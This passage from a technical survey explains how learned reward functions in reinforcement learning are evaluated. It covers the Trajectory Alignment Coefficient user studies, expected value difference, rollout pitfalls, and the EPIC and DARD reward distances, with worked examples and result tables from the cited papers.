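They then tested whether the score helps people choose between reward functions. Eleven reinforcement learning practitioners worked on Hungry-Thirsty, a 4 by 4 grid in which an agent must find food and water and can't eat while thirsty. In each round, they saw two reward functions and had to pick the one that better matched an expert's ranking of 12 trajectories. Without TAC, 65% of their picks were the reward function that trained better agents. This rose to 93% with TAC, and to 95% if they also saw a plot of the two rankings.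 The paper's headline figure of a 41% improvement is relative. Their average rating of mental workload, on a scale from 1 to 7, fell from 3.19 to below 2.

The "expert" in this study was the task's own performance measure, the number of steps the agent spends without hunger. The researchers also used it to decide which reward trained better agents. The study therefore shows that TAC conveys the information in a good ranking, but not that a person's ranking would be good enough.

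In a second study, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners to set the eight weights of a reward for Lunar Lander, in which a spacecraft must land on a pad. One of the researchers had watched 148 pairs of video clips and chosen the better landing in each, and participants saw 15 of these pairs. All 11 could see each trajectory's return under their current weights, but only six also saw TAC. Agents trained on those six people's rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other five.

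The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.042), but the standard errors were 18 and 20 percentage points, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain. Still, a single summary number seemed to help people even though they already had the returns behind it.

Muslimani and colleagues also made a smooth version of TAC that an algorithm can maximise directly. In Hopper, a one-legged simulated robot, agents trained on the resulting rewards had a mean true return of 1,011, against 2,540 for agents trained on the true reward. This gap may not be purely a learning error, because the human raters may have valued something other than the built-in reward. If an algorithm trains on TAC, evaluators need to test the learned reward on new pairs, as with any other training objective.

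### Scoring the policy

Expected value difference (EVD) measures what a reward error costs in behaviour:

EVD = G(π*) − G(π̂),

where G is the expected true return, π* is optimal under the true reward and π̂ is optimal under the learned one. This is the regret of the learned reward. The flawed reward in the two-state task has an EVD of 10 − 5.3 = 4.7 from s0, while the shaped reward has an EVD of 0.

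Levine, Popović and Koltun (2011), in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, used this score to compare their algorithm with earlier ones on small tasks. Their algorithm assumes a noisy expert, but they scored the best deterministic policy under each learned reward, explaining that scoring noisy policies would have been unfair to competing methods that did not assume noise. They also computed EVD in four new random environments for each learned reward, to test whether the method had identified the relevant features.

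EVD can also score Bayesian methods. *Kernel Density Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* draws rewards from the posterior and computes the EVD of the optimal policy for each draw. *Stochastic Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) does much the same with a learned distribution over reward weights. This avoids choosing one reward to represent the posterior, but it penalises justified uncertainty, because a posterior with an excellent mean reward function can still contain many draws that lead to bad policies.

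Ties can distort EVD. If the learned reward is zero everywhere, every policy is optimal under it, so the score depends on which one the planner returns. In the two-state task, this reward would get a perfect score if the planner broke ties in favour of s1.

EVD is also in the units of the true reward, which makes it hard to compare across tasks. Many papers therefore rescale the return so that a random policy scores 0 and the expert scores 1:

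normalised return = (G(π) − G(π_random)) / (G(π_expert) − G(π_random)).

In the two-state task, a policy that picks its next state at random has an expected return of 5. The policy that switches at every step gets 5.3. This is 53% of the best possible return, but its normalised return is only about 0.05.

Normalised return depends on how good the expert is. *A Survey of Imitation Learning Methods, Environments and Metrics* (Gavenski, Meneguzzi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a task that counts as solved at a return of 100 and on which a random policy gets 0. An agent with a return of 75 scores 1 if its expert also got 75, but 0.75 if its expert got 100. An agent can score well above 1 if its expert is noisy. The noisy expert that chooses s1 about 73% of the time has a return of about 7.3, so an agent that recovers the true reward and acts optimally has a normalised return of about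 2.2.

Averages can mislead as well. If agents scored from 0 to 100 have a mean of 50 and a median of 20, half scored 20 or less, which the mean alone doesn't show. Gavenski and colleagues also warn that some researchers run the agent from the same seeds that produced the demonstrations, so it starts where the teacher started and may only need to repeat the demonstrations.

### How the rollout method goes wrong

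On a small grid, an evaluator can compute the best policy for a learned reward exactly. On most continuous tasks, they have to train a policy instead, so the result depends on both the reward and the training. Gleave and colleagues describe two kinds of error caused by the rollout method.

A false negative occurs when the reward is right but training fails. A reward of 1 for reaching a distant goal and 0 elsewhere may be what the user wants, but an agent that starts by moving at random may never reach the goal and so never receive any reward. A shaped version of the same reward could guide the agent to the goal, so the rollout method would give the two versions very different scores even though they are equivalent.

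When a policy trained on the learned reward fails, one check is to train another on the true reward with the same algorithm and number of steps. If that policy also fails, the learned reward is not the cause. In the Lunar Lander study, agents trained on the task's default reward landed on the pad every time, so the algorithm could solve the task. This check can't rule out every false negative, since a learned reward can be correct and still be harder to train on than the true one.

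A false positive occurs when a wrong reward happens to produce the right behaviour. Gleave and colleagues imagine an agent that can reach three states, A, B and C. The user prefers A to B and B to C, but the learner infers that A is best, C second and B worst. The agent goes to A, as the user wants, and its return is perfect. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the state the user likes least. More testing in the original environment would not reveal the error, because the agent never has to choose between B and C. A ranking score would reveal it if the test included a comparison of B and C.

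This also happens with learned rewards. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) describes a reward model trained on a grid task called CoinFlipGoal. Its outputs differed substantially from the true reward, and adding a second goal block in another task, TwoGoals, distorted them further. Yet policies trained on the learned and true rewards had almost identical returns in both tasks. So even a test in a changed environment can miss an error if the change doesn't make the error affect the policy's return.

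Weak training can also hide a faulty reward, because training may end before the agent finds the fault. In a simulated glucose-monitoring task in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), new policies trained on a repaired reward were close to optimal at first, but got worse when training ran for many more steps than the researchers had used while learning the reward. Reports of rollout scores therefore need to state how long the policy was trained.

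The method also takes a lot of computation. To score one reward in Lunar Lander, Muslimani and colleagues trained agents with five seeds, took five versions of each agent from near the end of training, and ran each version for five episodes, or 125 episodes in all.

### Which policy the return belongs to

Papers that report a policy's true return may measure any of three policies. The first is the generator policy, which trained alongside the reward. Its return tests whether the whole procedure produced a good agent. The second is a policy trained from scratch on the finished reward in the same environment, which tests whether a policy can learn the task from the reward without the training history. The third is a new policy trained on the finished reward in a different environment, which tests whether a policy can still learn the task from the reward under new conditions.

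*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates* (2021) reports separate scores for the learned reward and the learned policy. Expected value difference (EVD) uses the optimal policy for the learned reward, while "stochastic EVD" uses the policy the algorithm returned. According to the paper, a low EVD may indicate a better reward, and a low stochastic EVD a better policy.

The performance of the generator policy and of new policies trained on the learned reward can move in opposite directions. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) learned rewards from simulated comparisons in HalfCheetah, where a simulated two-legged robot runs. They varied how long the generator policy trained between rounds of comparisons, for a total of 1 million to 8 million steps, and kept the number of comparisons the same. For each setting, they learned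 ten rewards and trained five new policies on each. When the generator policy trained longer, it got better but the new policies got worse.

They suggest that a well-trained generator produces mostly good trajectories, so the comparisons contain little information about bad behaviour. This doesn't harm the generator, which rarely behaves badly by then, but a new policy starts out behaving badly, and the reward is least reliable for that behaviour.

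A second experiment, in a small grid with two rooms, supports this explanation. The agent should stay in the inner room, and the generator policies mostly did, which left few comparisons from the outer room. Reward networks sometimes mistakenly gave high values to states there. With a single network, new policies did much worse than their generators almost as often as they did much better. When McKinney and colleagues averaged the outputs of five networks, every new policy did at least as well as its generator. The generators' results barely changed, so scoring only the generators would have hidden the improvement.

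Later results show that this failure is not inevitable. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* repeated the test with new seeds in traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic simulation, and the new policies were close to optimal in all three after the original amount of training. However, Gleave and colleagues had earlier found a large gap for AIRL in the PointMaze task. Only a test can show which case applies, so a paper that reports just the generator's return has not shown that its reward works.

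### The case for policy return

People usually learn a reward to get an agent that does a task well, and policy return measures how well it does. The other scores count errors that may never affect the agent's performance. If the learned reward is wrong about a corner of the grid far from any reasonable route, a correlation over all the cells will fall, but the drone will still reach its goal. Return also weights each error by its consequences, while ranking accuracy treats a mistake about two nearly equal trajectories the same as a mistake that leads to a crash.

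Policy return is the only one of these scores we can use to compare reward-learning methods with behavioural cloning and GAIL, which don't output a reusable reward. McKinney and colleagues accept that a user who only needs a policy that works passably in the training environment can keep the generator policy and discard the reward. But they argue that such a method has learned a policy rather than a reward.

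The choice of score therefore depends on whether the user will keep the policy or the learned reward. If they keep the policy, the right measure is its true return. If they keep the reward, they may later use it to train a stronger algorithm or apply it in a changed environment, and the best guide is the true return of a policy retrained under those conditions. Users can rarely test all such conditions in advance, and Gleave and colleagues point out that a test that treats the reward as a black box is predictive only for the transitions it visits.

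## EPIC: comparing rewards without training a policy

To score learned rewards without training a policy, Gleave and colleagues proposed the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC) in 2020. EPIC is a distance between two reward functions that ignores differences in scaling and shaping. An evaluator first converts both rewards to a canonical form, which is the same for all rewards that differ only by shaping, and then measures how strongly the two canonical rewards correlate.

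### The canonical form

The canonical form of a reward R is

C(R)(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + E[γR(s′,A,S′) − R(s,A,S′) − γR(S,A,S′)].

The lower-case letters stand for the transition whose reward we are converting, and the capitals stand for random draws. S and S′ come independently from the same distribution over states, and A comes from a distribution over actions. The evaluator chooses both distributions, so the formula doesn't involve the environment's dynamics.

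An abbreviation makes the formula easier to read. Let m(s) be the average reward for going from s to a randomly drawn state with a randomly drawn action, and let m̄ be the average of m(s) over states. Then

C(R)(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + γm(s′) − m(s) − γm̄.

The two middle terms are potential shaping with m as the potential, and the last term is a constant. The canonical form is therefore a shaped version of R and has the same optimal policies.

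Shaping R with a potential Φ, whose average over states is Φ̄, changes each term of the canonical form as follows.

| Term | Change caused by the shaping |
|---|---|
| R(s,a,s′) | γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) |
| γm(s′) | γ²Φ̄ − γΦ(s′) |
| −m(s) | Φ(s) − γΦ̄ |
| −γm̄ | γΦ̄ − γ²Φ̄ |

The changes add up to zero. The term γm(s′) cancels the potential of the next state, −m(s) cancels the potential of the current state, and −γm̄ removes the constants these two terms leave behind.

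In the two-state task, the reward depends only on the current and next states, so we only need a distribution over states, which we take to be uniform. Under the shaped reward, the average reward is (0 − 8)/2 = −4 for transitions from s0, (10 + 2)/2 = 6 for transitions from s1, and 1 overall. The canonical reward for moving from s0 to s1 is then −8 + 0.9 × 6 − (−4) − 0.9 × 1 = 0.5. The table lists the other results, including those for the flawed reward, which gives 0.4 instead of 1 for staying in s1.

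| Move | True | Canonical | Shaped | Canonical | Flawed | Canonical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s0 → s0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.365 |
| s0 → s1 | 1 | 0.5 | −8 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.365 |
| s1 → s0 | 0 | −0.5 | 10 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.065 |
| s1 → s1 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.065 |

### From canonical rewards to a distance

The canonical form removes shaping but not scaling, because tripling a reward also triples its canonical form. Pearson correlation removes the scaling. If ρ is the correlation between the two canonical rewards, the EPIC distance is

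√((1 − ρ)/2).

The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, 1 for a reward and its negative, and about 0.71 for uncorrelated rewards. The correlation is an average over transitions, so the evaluator must also choose how to weight them, and this weighting is called the coverage distribution.

If the four moves in the two-state task have equal weight, the EPIC distance from the true reward is 0 for the shaped reward and 0.30 for the flawed one. Mean squared error and both raw correlations wrongly rank the flawed reward above the shaped one.

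EPIC ignores only scaling and shaping, so it counts S′-redistribution as a difference. This is reasonable if people may use the reward in a new environment. But demonstrations from one environment can't determine how reward is distributed over next states, so a learned reward can have a positive distance from the true reward even if the learner made no mistake. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes DARD, a later distance that takes the dynamics into account.

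EPIC is a pseudometric, so it satisfies the triangle inequality: the distance from A to C is at most the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C. Gleave and colleagues suggest using this property when the true reward takes a lot of work to evaluate, for example because a person must judge each value. A benchmark's builder could build a proxy reward once, within distance ε of the true one. A learned reward at distance d from the proxy is then at most d + ε from the true reward.

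### Estimating the distance from samples

On a small task, an evaluator can calculate the averages exactly. On a continuous task, Gleave and colleagues draw one batch of transitions from the coverage distribution and a second batch of random state-action pairs. For each transition in the first batch, they estimate m(s) and m(s′) by averaging the reward over the second batch. They leave out the constant γm̄, which doesn't affect a correlation. With 32,768 samples in each batch, this takes about a billion evaluations of the reward function but only 65,536 steps in the simulator.

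To compute the averages, the evaluator must be able to query the reward function for any combination of states and action. If there is only a dataset of recorded rewards, some combinations will be missing, and *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) shows that part of the shaping then stays in the canonical form. For example, if the records for the two-state task lack the move from s1 to s0 and we compute the averages from the other three moves, the distance between the true reward and its shaped version rises from 0 to 0.86. This is larger than the distance between two unrelated rewards.

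### What a small distance guarantees

Gleave and colleagues prove an upper limit on the regret of a learned reward R̂. For tasks with finitely many states and actions,

regret ≤ (16K / (1 − γ)) × ‖R‖₂ × EPIC(R, R̂),

where ‖R‖₂ is the root mean square of the true reward. K describes how well the coverage distribution matches the behaviour of two policies, the optimal one for R and the optimal one for R̂. Neither policy may make any transition, at any time step, with more than K times the probability that the coverage distribution gives it.

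The number 16 comes from three steps in the proof. The average absolute gap between the two canonical rewards, each rescaled to a root mean square of 1, is at most twice the EPIC distance. This gap can make the agent misjudge the returns of both policies, which contributes another factor of 2. Converting the result back to the units of the original reward multiplies the bound by at most 4.

The limit on regret is very loose. In a task with 10 states, 4 actions and γ = 0.95, there are 10 × 4 × 10 = 400 possible transitions, so uniform coverage gives each a probability of 1/400. K = 400 is always large enough, because no policy makes a transition with a probability above 1. The factor 16K/(1 − γ) is 16 × 400/0.05 = 128,000. If every reward is 1 or −1, returns lie between −20 and 20, so the regret cannot exceed 40, but an EPIC distance of 0.01 gives a limit of 1,280.

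The limit falls below 40 only when the distance is less than about 0.0003. Even with 30 seeds, the EPIC estimates on PointMass, a simple continuous task, had 95% confidence intervals with an average width of 0.002, so an evaluator could hardly measure such a small distance.

K is smaller when the coverage distribution resembles what the two policies do, but the limit can still be far above the actual regret. In the two-state task, K is 4 and the limit for the flawed reward is about 136, while the actual regret from s0 is 4.7.

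The theorem is more useful as a qualitative guarantee. As the EPIC distance approaches 0, so does the regret in any environment that meets the condition on K, including untested ones. A rollout score measures regret only in the environment where the evaluator ran the policy.

In continuous tasks, an optimal policy may follow a single path that has zero probability under the coverage distribution. Changing the rewards along that path could then cause any amount of regret without affecting the distance. Gleave and colleagues rule this out by also assuming that the reward can't change abruptly between nearby transitions.

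A large EPIC distance doesn't guarantee that the policy will be bad, because no distance between rewards can guarantee a minimum regret in every environment. For example, if a storm is so strong that the wind determines the drone's every move, and the reward depends only on where the drone is, all policies have the same expected return. The regret is then zero for every learned reward, even the negative of the true one. A distance can guarantee a minimum regret only if it is defined for a particular environment, as in *STARC* (2023). *STARC* also proves that no distance of EPIC's type meets its stricter standard for an upper limit on regret.

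### Tests on hand-written rewards

Gleave and colleagues first tested EPIC on rewards they wrote themselves, so they knew which pairs were equivalent. In one test on a 3 by 3 grid, a reward called Dense looks quite different from another called Sparse but is a scaled and shaped version of it, and EPIC gives a distance of 0 between them.

Two other rewards, Path and Cliff, have the same optimal policy when every move succeeds, so the rollout method could wrongly treat them as equivalent. The EPIC distance between them is 0.27. The difference matters if the agent sometimes slips in the wrong direction. Under Cliff, the best policy is then to walk along the top row and accept a penalty of 1, because walking along the middle row risks a fall with a penalty of 4.

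"Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions" compares EPIC with two baselines it also introduces, episode return correlation (ERC) and Nearest Point in Equivalence Class (NPEC). ERC compares episode returns instead of individual rewards. NPEC searches for the scaled and shaped version of one reward that is closest to the other, then divides the remaining gap by the gap that a zero reward would leave, so that the result lies between 0 and 1.

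On continuous tasks, NPEC trains a neural network to find the best potential, but often doesn't find it. In PointMass, NPEC gave a distance of 0.58 for two equivalent rewards, about as bad as ERC's 0.56, while EPIC gave less than 0.001. In HalfCheetah and Hopper, NPEC's estimates often exceeded 1, its theoretical maximum.

EPIC was also fast. A quick version made 25 comparisons between PointMass rewards in 17 seconds, with confidence intervals at most 0.023 wide. NPEC took more than 8 hours according to the paper's table of run times (the main text gives 31 hours), and its intervals were up to 0.32 wide. Training policies on the rewards, with three seeds each, would have taken about 4 hours.

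ERC did better than EPIC at detecting similarities between running and backflipping rewards in Hopper. EPIC put these rewards about 0.71 apart, as if they were unrelated, while ERC gave smaller distances when both rewards favoured the same direction of travel.

### Learned rewards in a maze

The main experiment with learned rewards used PointMaze, a task from Fu and colleagues' work on AIRL in which a point mass must get around a wall to reach a goal. Gleave and colleagues learned rewards in four ways. They trained a regression network on examples labelled with the true reward, and a preference model on simulated comparisons of short trajectories. They also trained two versions of AIRL on 100,000 time steps of expert demonstrations, one with a reward that depends only on the state and one with a reward that also depends on the action.

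They measured each reward's EPIC distance from the true reward using transitions from a random policy, an expert, and a mixture that switches between the two. They then trained new policies on each reward with nine seeds, both in the original maze and in one with the wall moved. A policy trained in the original maze would run into the moved wall. The last two columns give the mean true return, where values closer to zero are better.

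| Reward | Distance, random | Distance, expert | Distance, mixture | Return, original maze | Return, changed maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Regression | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| AIRL, state only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, state and action | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
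| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

Leaving Mirage aside for now, the rewards with small distances produced good policies in both mazes, and the rewards with large distances produced poor ones. EPIC used only data from the original maze, yet its large distances correctly predicted poor policies in the other maze too. Distance and regret also moved together when the researchers scored versions of the rewards from partway through training.

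However, the experiment separates two good rewards from two bad ones, which is a fairly easy test. EPIC didn't predict the order of the two good rewards in the changed maze. The regression reward was closer to the true reward under all three coverage distributions, yet policies trained on the preference reward did better there than policies trained on either the regression reward or the true reward. The confidence intervals for the preference and true rewards don't overlap, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The preference reward was probably easier to learn from, and a distance between rewards doesn't measure that.

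The comparison also doesn't show that preference learning is generally better than AIRL. The regression and preference models trained on fresh samples from a coverage distribution, the same kind of data that EPIC uses for scoring, while AIRL's demonstrations came only from the expert. However, the researchers trained AIRL with five seeds and kept the best result, which favours AIRL.

AIRL produced good generator policies but poor rewards. The state-only version's generator had a return of −5.43 in the original maze, close to the expert's, but new policies trained on the finished reward got −27.3. For the state-action version, the returns were −5.05 and −30.7, respectively.

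Gleave and colleagues suggest that the AIRL rewards are reasonable for the transitions the generator makes but not for those a new policy makes while it learns. The distances don't clearly support this. A successful generator should behave much like the expert, yet the rewards were at distances of 0.52 and 0.93 from the true reward on the expert's transitions. The generator may instead have learned the task from the rewards it received earlier in training.

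### Which transitions to compare

Gleave and colleagues designed the Mirage reward to make distances like EPIC misleading. It matches the true reward everywhere except near one "mirage" state on the far side of the maze, where it is higher than at the real goal. An agent trained on Mirage has a very poor true return. But a random policy rarely reaches the mirage, and an expert has no reason to go there. When the distance is computed on transitions from either policy, Mirage therefore seems closer to the true reward than any of the learned rewards do.

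With the mixture, the agent sometimes reaches the mirage because expert steps take it around the wall and random steps take it away from the direct path. This raises the distance to 0.397, which reveals the problem.

Mirage doesn't contradict the regret theorem, because the theorem requires the coverage distribution to include the transitions of the policy that is optimal for the *learned* reward, and that policy goes to the mirage. But an evaluator usually has to train this policy to find out where it goes, and EPIC was meant to make such training unnecessary. A mixture of random and expert behaviour is an easier substitute, but it would miss a mirage that neither behaviour comes near.

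The exact choice of coverage distribution mattered less for the four learned rewards. Their EPIC ranking was the same under all three distributions in the table, and no reward's EPIC distance changed by as much as a factor of two. NPEC was much less stable. With random transitions, the NPEC distance from the true reward was 96 times as large for the state-only AIRL reward as for the preference reward, but with expert transitions it was only twice as large. For ERC, the ratio fell from 22 to about 1.5.

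The researchers also tried four deliberately bad distributions. EPIC's ranking stayed the same under two that included physically impossible jumps. One shuffled the states and actions that a random policy had visited, and the other drew positions and velocities from a bell curve. According to the paper's results table, the ranking changed under the other two, although the text mentions only one change. When the agent was confined to a small square away from the goal, the regression reward, which was excellent in the main test, had a distance of 0.705, about the same as an unrelated reward. The last distribution, which followed a policy that heads for the wrong corner, reversed the order of the two AIRL rewards. Mirage seemed almost perfect under three of the four distributions and had a distance of only 0.04 under the remaining one.

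Gleave and colleagues recommend a coverage distribution that includes a broad range of plausible transitions. A distribution that is too narrow leaves out transitions where the reward may be wrong, while one that is too broad makes much of the EPIC distance depend on transitions that can't happen and makes K in the regret bound larger than necessary.

The distribution over states in the canonical form should be broad too, so that no single error has much influence. If it is uniform over the drone's 400 cells and the actions are also uniform, an error of 1 in the reward for one transition changes the shaping that the canonical form applies by at most about 0.0005. If the distribution is concentrated on a few cells, an error there could distort the canonical rewards of many other transitions.

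An evaluator can compute EPIC under several coverage distributions with little extra computation. If the resulting distances differ widely, as they do for Mirage, that is a sign that the reward is wrong in a region that only some of the distributions cover. Similar distances are weaker evidence that the reward is right, because all the distributions may miss the same region.

### EPIC in papers from 2025 and 2026

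Some recent papers report EPIC, mostly to supplement policy scores. *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Mone, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2026) studies demonstrations from several experts with different goals. Its method, CoMI-IRL, groups similar trajectories and learns a separate reward for each group with AIRL or GAIL. The paper compares CoMI-IRL with an earlier method, Ess-InfoGAIL, on five simulated robots, using both the return of the learned policies and the EPIC distance between the learned and true rewards.

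On four of the robots, the better version of CoMI-IRL had mean EPIC distances of 0.34 to 0.58, compared with 0.62 to 0.79 for Ess-InfoGAIL. CoMI-IRL's rewards were better, but some were still closer to the score of an unrelated reward (0.71) than to a perfect score (0). A method can also produce policies that perform well while its rewards have a high EPIC distance. In Hopper, Ess-InfoGAIL's policies performed well when the researchers told it the correct number of behaviours, but its rewards had a distance of 0.70.

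The fifth robot is an arm called Reacher, whose true reward depends only on how close the fingertip is to its target. CoMI-IRL put elbow-up and elbow-down trajectories in separate groups, so each learned reward also penalised the other elbow position. The average EPIC distance with AIRL was 0.71, and it fell to 0.54 when Mone and colleagues combined the rewards by taking the highest value at each point. EPIC can add to a policy score here because the return of a policy that always keeps its elbow up would not reveal this kind of error.

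Other papers adapt EPIC or use simpler scores. *Subtask-Aware Visual Reward Learning from Segmented Demonstrations* (2025) defines a version of EPIC for rewards that depend only on camera images. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.92 between its method's estimates of mean return and the true values.

The largest recent test of whether EPIC predicts performance gives a much less favourable result than the 2020 maze experiment. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) studies rewards that language models write as code and revise based on how the trained policies behave. The evaluation problem is the same as for rewards inferred from demonstrations. The paper measures the EPIC distance between each method's best reward and the task's built-in reward on ten robot-arm tasks and four MuJoCo tasks, with ten seeds and five rounds of revision.

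All the methods produced rewards much closer to the built-in reward than random rewards were. On the robot-arm tasks, their average distances were about 0.2 to 0.3, compared with 0.65 for random rewards. On the MuJoCo tasks, they were 0.3 to 0.45, compared with 0.74. But within a task, the distance had almost no relation to how well the policies performed. The rank correlation was −0.08 on the robot-arm tasks and 0.08 on the MuJoCo tasks, although it reached 0.4 or −0.4 on individual tasks. Revising the rewards generally didn't bring them closer to the built-in reward.

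This has several possible explanations. The transitions all came from a competent policy, so the distances could not reflect reward errors that a policy meets early in training or after a mistake, as we would expect from the Mirage example. The robot-arm benchmark also scores policies by whether they complete the task, not by how much built-in reward they collect. A reward that differs from the built-in one may also be easier to learn from, as the preference reward seems to have been in the changed maze. The maze experiment compared a few rewards of very different quality, so it could not show whether EPIC can rank rewards that are all fairly good.

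## Distances that take the environment's dynamics into account

EPIC's canonical form relies on average rewards, and most of the transitions in those averages can't happen. In one step, the drone can reach at most five cells (its own and the four next to it), but EPIC averages over jumps to all 400. The impossible jumps never occur in the data used to train a learned reward, so the reward's values for them are arbitrary, but they still affect the distance.

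In the two-state task, an arbitrary reward value for one impossible transition can greatly distort the EPIC distance. The action determines the next state, so an agent can't choose to leave s1 and still end up there. Suppose a learned reward is correct for all four possible transitions but 100 too high for this impossible one. With uniform distributions over states and actions, the error raises the average reward for transitions from s1 by 25, which distorts the canonical reward of every transition that starts or ends in s1. The EPIC distance from the true reward is then 0.40. The flawed reward, which halves the agent's return, has a distance of only 0.30, so it ranks better than a reward that is correct for every possible transition.

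### DARD: averaging over moves that can happen

To avoid this problem, Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, proposed the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD). Like EPIC, DARD transforms both rewards and then measures how strongly the results correlate. The transformed reward is

C(R)(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + E[γR(s′,A,S″) − R(s,A,S′) − γR(S′,A,S″)],

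where A is a random action, S′ is a state that could follow s, and S″ is a state that could follow s′. EPIC draws these states from everywhere.

Potential-based shaping still cancels because the first three terms cancel the potentials of s and s′, and the last term cancels the potentials of S′ and S″ that remain.

The last term can still include impossible transitions, because S″ follows s′ rather than S′. If the drone moves one cell to the right in the middle of the grid, S′ and S″ each have five possible values. Of the 25 combinations, 12 are moves the drone could make, and the other 13 are jumps of two or three cells. These jumps are much closer to the training data than a jump across the whole grid. In the two-state task, DARD never uses the impossible transition, so the reward that was wrong only on that transition has a distance of 0.

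DARD needs a transition model, which is a simulator or a trained network that predicts the next state for any state and action. The shaping terms cancel even if the model is wrong, so DARD still treats rewards that differ only by shaping as equivalent. But if the model predicts impossible transitions, DARD may separate two rewards that agree on all possible ones. If the model misses possible transitions, DARD may overlook a real difference. Wulfe and colleagues give the example of a driving model that never predicts a collision because collisions are rare. Two rewards that differ only on collisions could then seem equivalent, unless the evaluator compares them on transitions that include some collisions.

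### Bouncing balls and a robot arm

Wulfe and colleagues tested DARD on two continuous tasks. In Bouncing Balls, an agent must reach a goal while avoiding balls that bounce at random. In Reacher, a robot arm must bring its fingertip to a target.

They wrote two of the rewards by hand. One was a shaped version of the true reward, and the other was the same shaped reward except that it returned random noise for every impossible transition. They also trained two regression networks to predict the shaped reward. One learned from ordinary transitions, and the other from transitions with randomly swapped actions and next states, so that its training data included the kind of mismatched transitions that EPIC uses. They also trained a preference model on simulated comparisons. They repeated the procedure five times, with new data, learned rewards and policies each time. The table gives each reward's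 mean distances from the true reward, measured on a random policy's transitions, and the mean true return of the policies trained on it.

| Reward | Balls: DARD | Balls: EPIC | Balls: return | Reacher: DARD | Reacher: EPIC | Reacher: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0 | 9.6 | 0 | 0 | 82.4 |
| Shaped | 0 | 0 | 12.0 | 0 | 0 | 78.4 |
| Noise on impossible transitions | 0 | 0.642 | 12.2 | 0 | 0.529 | 83.4 |
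| Regression, swapped transitions | 0.012 | 0.014 | 11.9 | 0.031 | 0.027 | 80.4 |
| Regression, ordinary transitions | 0.028 | 0.690 | 12.0 | 0.050 | 0.182 | 82.3 |
| Preferences | 0.110 | 0.697 | 10.8 | 0.064 | 0.165 | 32.8 |

In Bouncing Balls, policies trained on the ordinary regression reward did well, but its EPIC distance was 0.690, about the same as an unrelated reward's. The distance for the other regression reward was only 0.014. The two networks differed only in their training data, which is good evidence that EPIC's error comes from values on transitions the ordinary network never trained on.

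In Reacher, the preference reward had a slightly smaller EPIC distance to the true reward than the ordinary regression reward did, even though policies trained on the two got returns of 32.8 and 82.3, respectively. The standard errors of these distances were 0.004 and 0.011, so the order could be due to chance. But the distances didn't separate a reward that works from one that doesn't, which is a more serious problem.

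DARD ordered the two correctly, with distances of 0.064 and 0.050. With standard errors of about 0.002, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small for such a large gap in return. (On an expert's transitions, the distances were 0.251 and 0.184.) In Bouncing Balls, the preference reward had a larger DARD distance of 0.110, yet policies trained on it did better than those trained on the true reward. An evaluator therefore can't use a DARD distance to predict how much return to expect, and distances from different tasks aren't comparable.

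In Bouncing Balls, policies trained on any of the learned rewards did well, so the evidence that DARD predicts returns better comes mainly from one pair of rewards in Reacher. Some design choices favoured DARD. Wulfe and colleagues deliberately gave the reward networks in Bouncing Balls inputs that go wrong on impossible jumps, such as the squared distance between successive positions. They also lengthened Reacher's time steps and added a bonus for reaching the goal, to make the rewards of neighbouring transitions more distinct.

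A further test in Reacher used 128 rewards with random weights on distance to the target, action size and reaching the goal. Policies trained on rewards with small DARD distances generally had high true returns. Most of the exceptions were rewards that gave the agent little guidance before it reached the goal, so training failed. This is the same false negative that the rollout method produces, and no distance between rewards can predict it.

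Replacing the simulator with a learned transition model barely changed most distances. The exception was Reacher with an expert's transitions, where the preference reward's distance dropped from 0.251 to 0.210 and the ordinary regression reward's from 0.184 to 0.143. The expert keeps the fingertip near the target, where a small movement determines whether the agent gets the bonus. The learned model predicted movements that were too large, so DARD compared fewer of the close cases in which the rewards disagreed.

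### Where neighbouring transitions have similar rewards

DARD works poorly when all the moves available from a state have nearly the same reward. Suppose the reward is minus the distance to a goal, which ranges from 0 to 1, and each step changes that distance by 0.01. A learned reward with random errors of about 0.01 correlates almost perfectly with the true reward across the whole space. But DARD subtracts the average reward of neighbouring transitions, which leaves differences no larger than the errors.

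Wulfe and colleagues found this problem in PointMaze, the task on which EPIC had done well. They trained a regression reward there and computed its distance from the true reward on random and expert transitions. The EPIC distances were 0.015 and 0.034, while the DARD distances were 0.195 and 0.480. When they made each time step five times as long, the DARD distances fell to 0.016 and 0.048.

The large DARD distances may have been partly right, since policies trained on the regression reward in the original maze had a mean return of −8.0, compared with −4.7 for policies trained on the true reward. Still, the distances fell sharply with longer steps, which supports the explanation that DARD was mostly measuring noise.

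### STARC: canonicalise, normalise, measure

DARD uses the dynamics to choose which rewards to average. It still counts S′-redistribution as a difference, even though this change is harmless as long as the dynamics stay the same. *STARC* defines a family of distances, STARC metrics (STAndardised Reward Comparison), that ignore scaling, shaping and S′-redistribution. Computing one takes three steps.

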